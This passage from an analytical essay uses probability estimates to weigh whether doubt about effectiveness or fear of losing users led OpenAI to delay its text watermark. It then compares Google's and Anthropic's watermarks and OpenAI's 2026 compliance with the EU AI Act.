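| The 99.9% accuracy figure | 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| The user survey | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| All three multiplied | 0.081 | 0.392 | 4.8 |

A company with doubts would almost certainly talk about circumvention and harm. A company afraid of losing users would probably say the same, because it could hardly tell teachers that it was protecting its sales to students who cheat. The statement thus favours doubt only slightly. Internal documents praising the tool's accuracy are less expected at a company that doubts it, and so is a survey about lost use. The probability of user loss is:

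0.392 ÷ (0.392 + 0.081) ≈ 83%

This multiplication treats the accuracy figure and the survey as independent, but both came from the same leak. Someone who wanted to embarrass OpenAI into releasing the watermark would have picked documents showing that it works and that the company was worried about its customers. Once the survey had leaked, the accuracy figure was likely to leak with it under either explanation. Without the accuracy figure, the products are 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for doubt and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for user loss:

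0.56 ÷ (0.56 + 0.27) ≈ 67%

Leaving the figure out completely is the cautious choice. If the two items are only partly dependent, the answer is between 67% and 83%. But the survey went through the same selection, so even 67% may be too high. If a doubting company had a 50% chance, rather than 30%, of producing a survey like this and having it leaked, the probability of user loss would fall to 55%. The leak also included the finding that 69% of users feared false accusations, which supports OpenAI's side and is some evidence that the leak was fair.

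### Where the calculation is weakest

A second problem with the accuracy figure is that it describes text nobody has tried to disguise, whereas OpenAI's objection was that people would disguise it. Suppose 100 students hand in essays written by ChatGPT. If 20 of them first reword the text with another model, the detector catches about 80. If 70 do so, it catches about 30, though it is still 99.9% effective on untouched text. An engineer could therefore believe the figure and still doubt the watermark. If the probability of seeing this figure if OpenAI doubted the watermark is raised from 0.3 to 0.6, the result for all three items falls from 83% to 71%, even if the items are independent.

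A watermark can be useful even if some people circumvent it. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* describes a realistic aim as making evasion harder, so that people can identify most AI-generated content from popular models. By that standard, catching 80 of 100 essays would be a success. OpenAI's objection is convincing mainly in the case of determined cheats and propagandists, who have a reason to make the effort.

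The calculation also assumes that only one explanation is true, but both causes may have operated. Suppose we add "both" as a third explanation and treat all three as equally likely at the start. Suppose also that a company moved by both has a 0.9 chance of making the statement and a 0.8 chance of producing the survey. Leaving out the accuracy figure again, the probabilities become about 17% for doubt alone, 36% for user loss alone and 46% for both. The probability that user loss played some part is then about 83% (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence), and the probability that doubt did is about 64%. A company with two motives is likely to leave evidence of each, so an investigator who never considers the combination will be too confident in whichever single cause has left more evidence.

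In this case the two causes also share a source. Willison points out that a student who wants to cheat can switch to a chatbot without a watermark, which makes watermarking both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage. In the adoption model, this means the chance that the measure works (*q*) is lower when fewer rivals use it. A rule that bound every chatbot would reduce both OpenAI's doubts that the watermark would work and its fear of losing users, so its conduct afterwards wouldn't show which had mattered more.

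Finally, the probabilities are judgements. Someone who starts out thinking doubt is three times as likely an explanation as user loss would end at about 41% for user loss, using only the statement and the survey. The calculation is still useful because a critic has to say which number is wrong and can see how much changing it affects the answer. The most influential number here is the probability that a doubting company would produce that survey.

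### Google and Anthropic

When the Journal's report appeared, Google was already watermarking the text of its Gemini chatbot with SynthID. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology* notes that OpenAI's tool worked in a similar way. Google used its watermark even though it openly acknowledged that thorough rewriting or translation weakened it, which was much the same weakness as OpenAI's tool had.

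*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) reports Google's test on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, in which users rated marked and unmarked responses about equally. This removes one possible reason for losing users, that the mark makes the writing worse. It doesn't test the reason in OpenAI's survey, since people who don't know about a mark can't avoid it. Google also gave the public no detector for Gemini's text at the time, so a student who used Gemini risked little. OpenAI could also have withheld its detector from the public, and its staff had discussed giving it only to educators or to companies that help schools find plagiarism. A limited release would have reduced the danger of false accusations, so that danger is a less convincing reason for not marking text at all.

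Anthropic's watermark provides some evidence of how users react when they know their text is marked. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes watermarks in text from its supported models worldwide, including text accessed through other companies' cloud services. Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* says that Anthropic uses a version of SynthID and that some people reported cancelling their subscriptions. One software engineer asked why he should accept a mark on his work when he didn't live in the EU. The fear of losing users therefore had some basis, but a few angry posts don't show how many left or whether they switched to a chatbot without a watermark.

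### What OpenAI did once the law required a mark

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form. New systems had to comply from 2 August 2026 and older ones by 2 December (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). The European Commission (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories of a voluntary code on how to comply.

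OpenAI announced its text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October. In an update to *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), OpenAI says it is extending its marks to text in the EU "to comply with the EU AI Act". According to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex would mark eligible users' text in the EU over the following weeks. For software developers who use OpenAI's models, the mark is off by default, but they could switch it on anywhere in the world. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector.

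OpenAI's own tests support its doubts. When set to raise a false alarm on about 1% of unmarked text, the detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and 95% of 400-token passages. It did much worse on mathematics, where a writer has less choice of words. Changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%. These results don't contradict the leaked 99.9% figure, which came from an earlier tool and assumed enough text, but they make it more believable that people at OpenAI had sincere doubts in 2024. Puccetti also found weaknesses in every method. If a mark survives editing, a forger can alter the text and leave the provider's mark on it, but marks that nobody can forge are easy to remove.

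OpenAI's conduct outside Europe is better evidence of its earlier motives than its compliance with a European law that carries large fines. Google and Anthropic now mark text outside Europe too, so OpenAI would lose fewer users to competitors by doing the same than it would have in 2024. It still decided against a worldwide default "at launch", saying that a regional start left it room to learn. This is some evidence that competition was not the only reason. However, people can still switch to models that don't mark their text, including ones they can download and alter, and two months is too short to tell a cautious start from a refusal.

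California has no matching duty for text. Its AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* says the duties cover only images, video and audio, with a penalty of $5,000 per violation per day. An earlier draft, reproduced in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, would have required providers to offer a detection tool for text as well. An amending law, SB 1000, passed on 30 September (CalMatters, 2026), but none of the changes TechInformed described while it was pending would extend the duties to text.

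OpenAI therefore marks text by default only where the law requires it, and lets its customers choose elsewhere. This policy fits doubt about the watermark and fear of losing users about equally well, so it hardly changes the odds between them. It does show that neither motive is strong enough to make OpenAI resist a legal duty, which is what a legislator would most want to know.

The fear of losing users probably made a difference to OpenAI's decision in 2023 and 2024 (the odds are roughly two to one). Rivalry describes that fear better than cost does, because the survey was about a case where a rival had no watermark. OpenAI's restraint outside Europe makes that description less certain than it was in 2024. The doubts were very likely sincere, and they may have been enough on their own to explain the decision.

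### Evidence that would settle it

Notes from the June 2024 meeting would be the most useful documents. If doubt about the watermark held OpenAI back, the company would probably have discussed how much tampering the watermark needed to survive, and perhaps set a target. Doubt would be the better explanation if the tool missed such a target, but fear of losing users would be more likely if the tool met it and the managers still waited. The engineers' earlier forecasts of how many people would remove the mark would also help.

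The full questionnaire from April 2023 might show whether rivalry or cost better explains why the watermark went unused, if OpenAI also asked users what they would do if every chatbot had one. If it didn't, a researcher could ask users now, though their answers may have changed since 2023.

OpenAI should soon be able to use its own records to estimate how marking text affects ChatGPT use, by comparing use in the EU and elsewhere before and after it began marking European text. If use in the EU hardly fell, and OpenAI still left text elsewhere unmarked, the fear of losing users would no longer explain that choice. If use fell sharply, the survey would look like a good forecast, and Anthropic's figures from August could show whether the users who left went to competitors without a mark.
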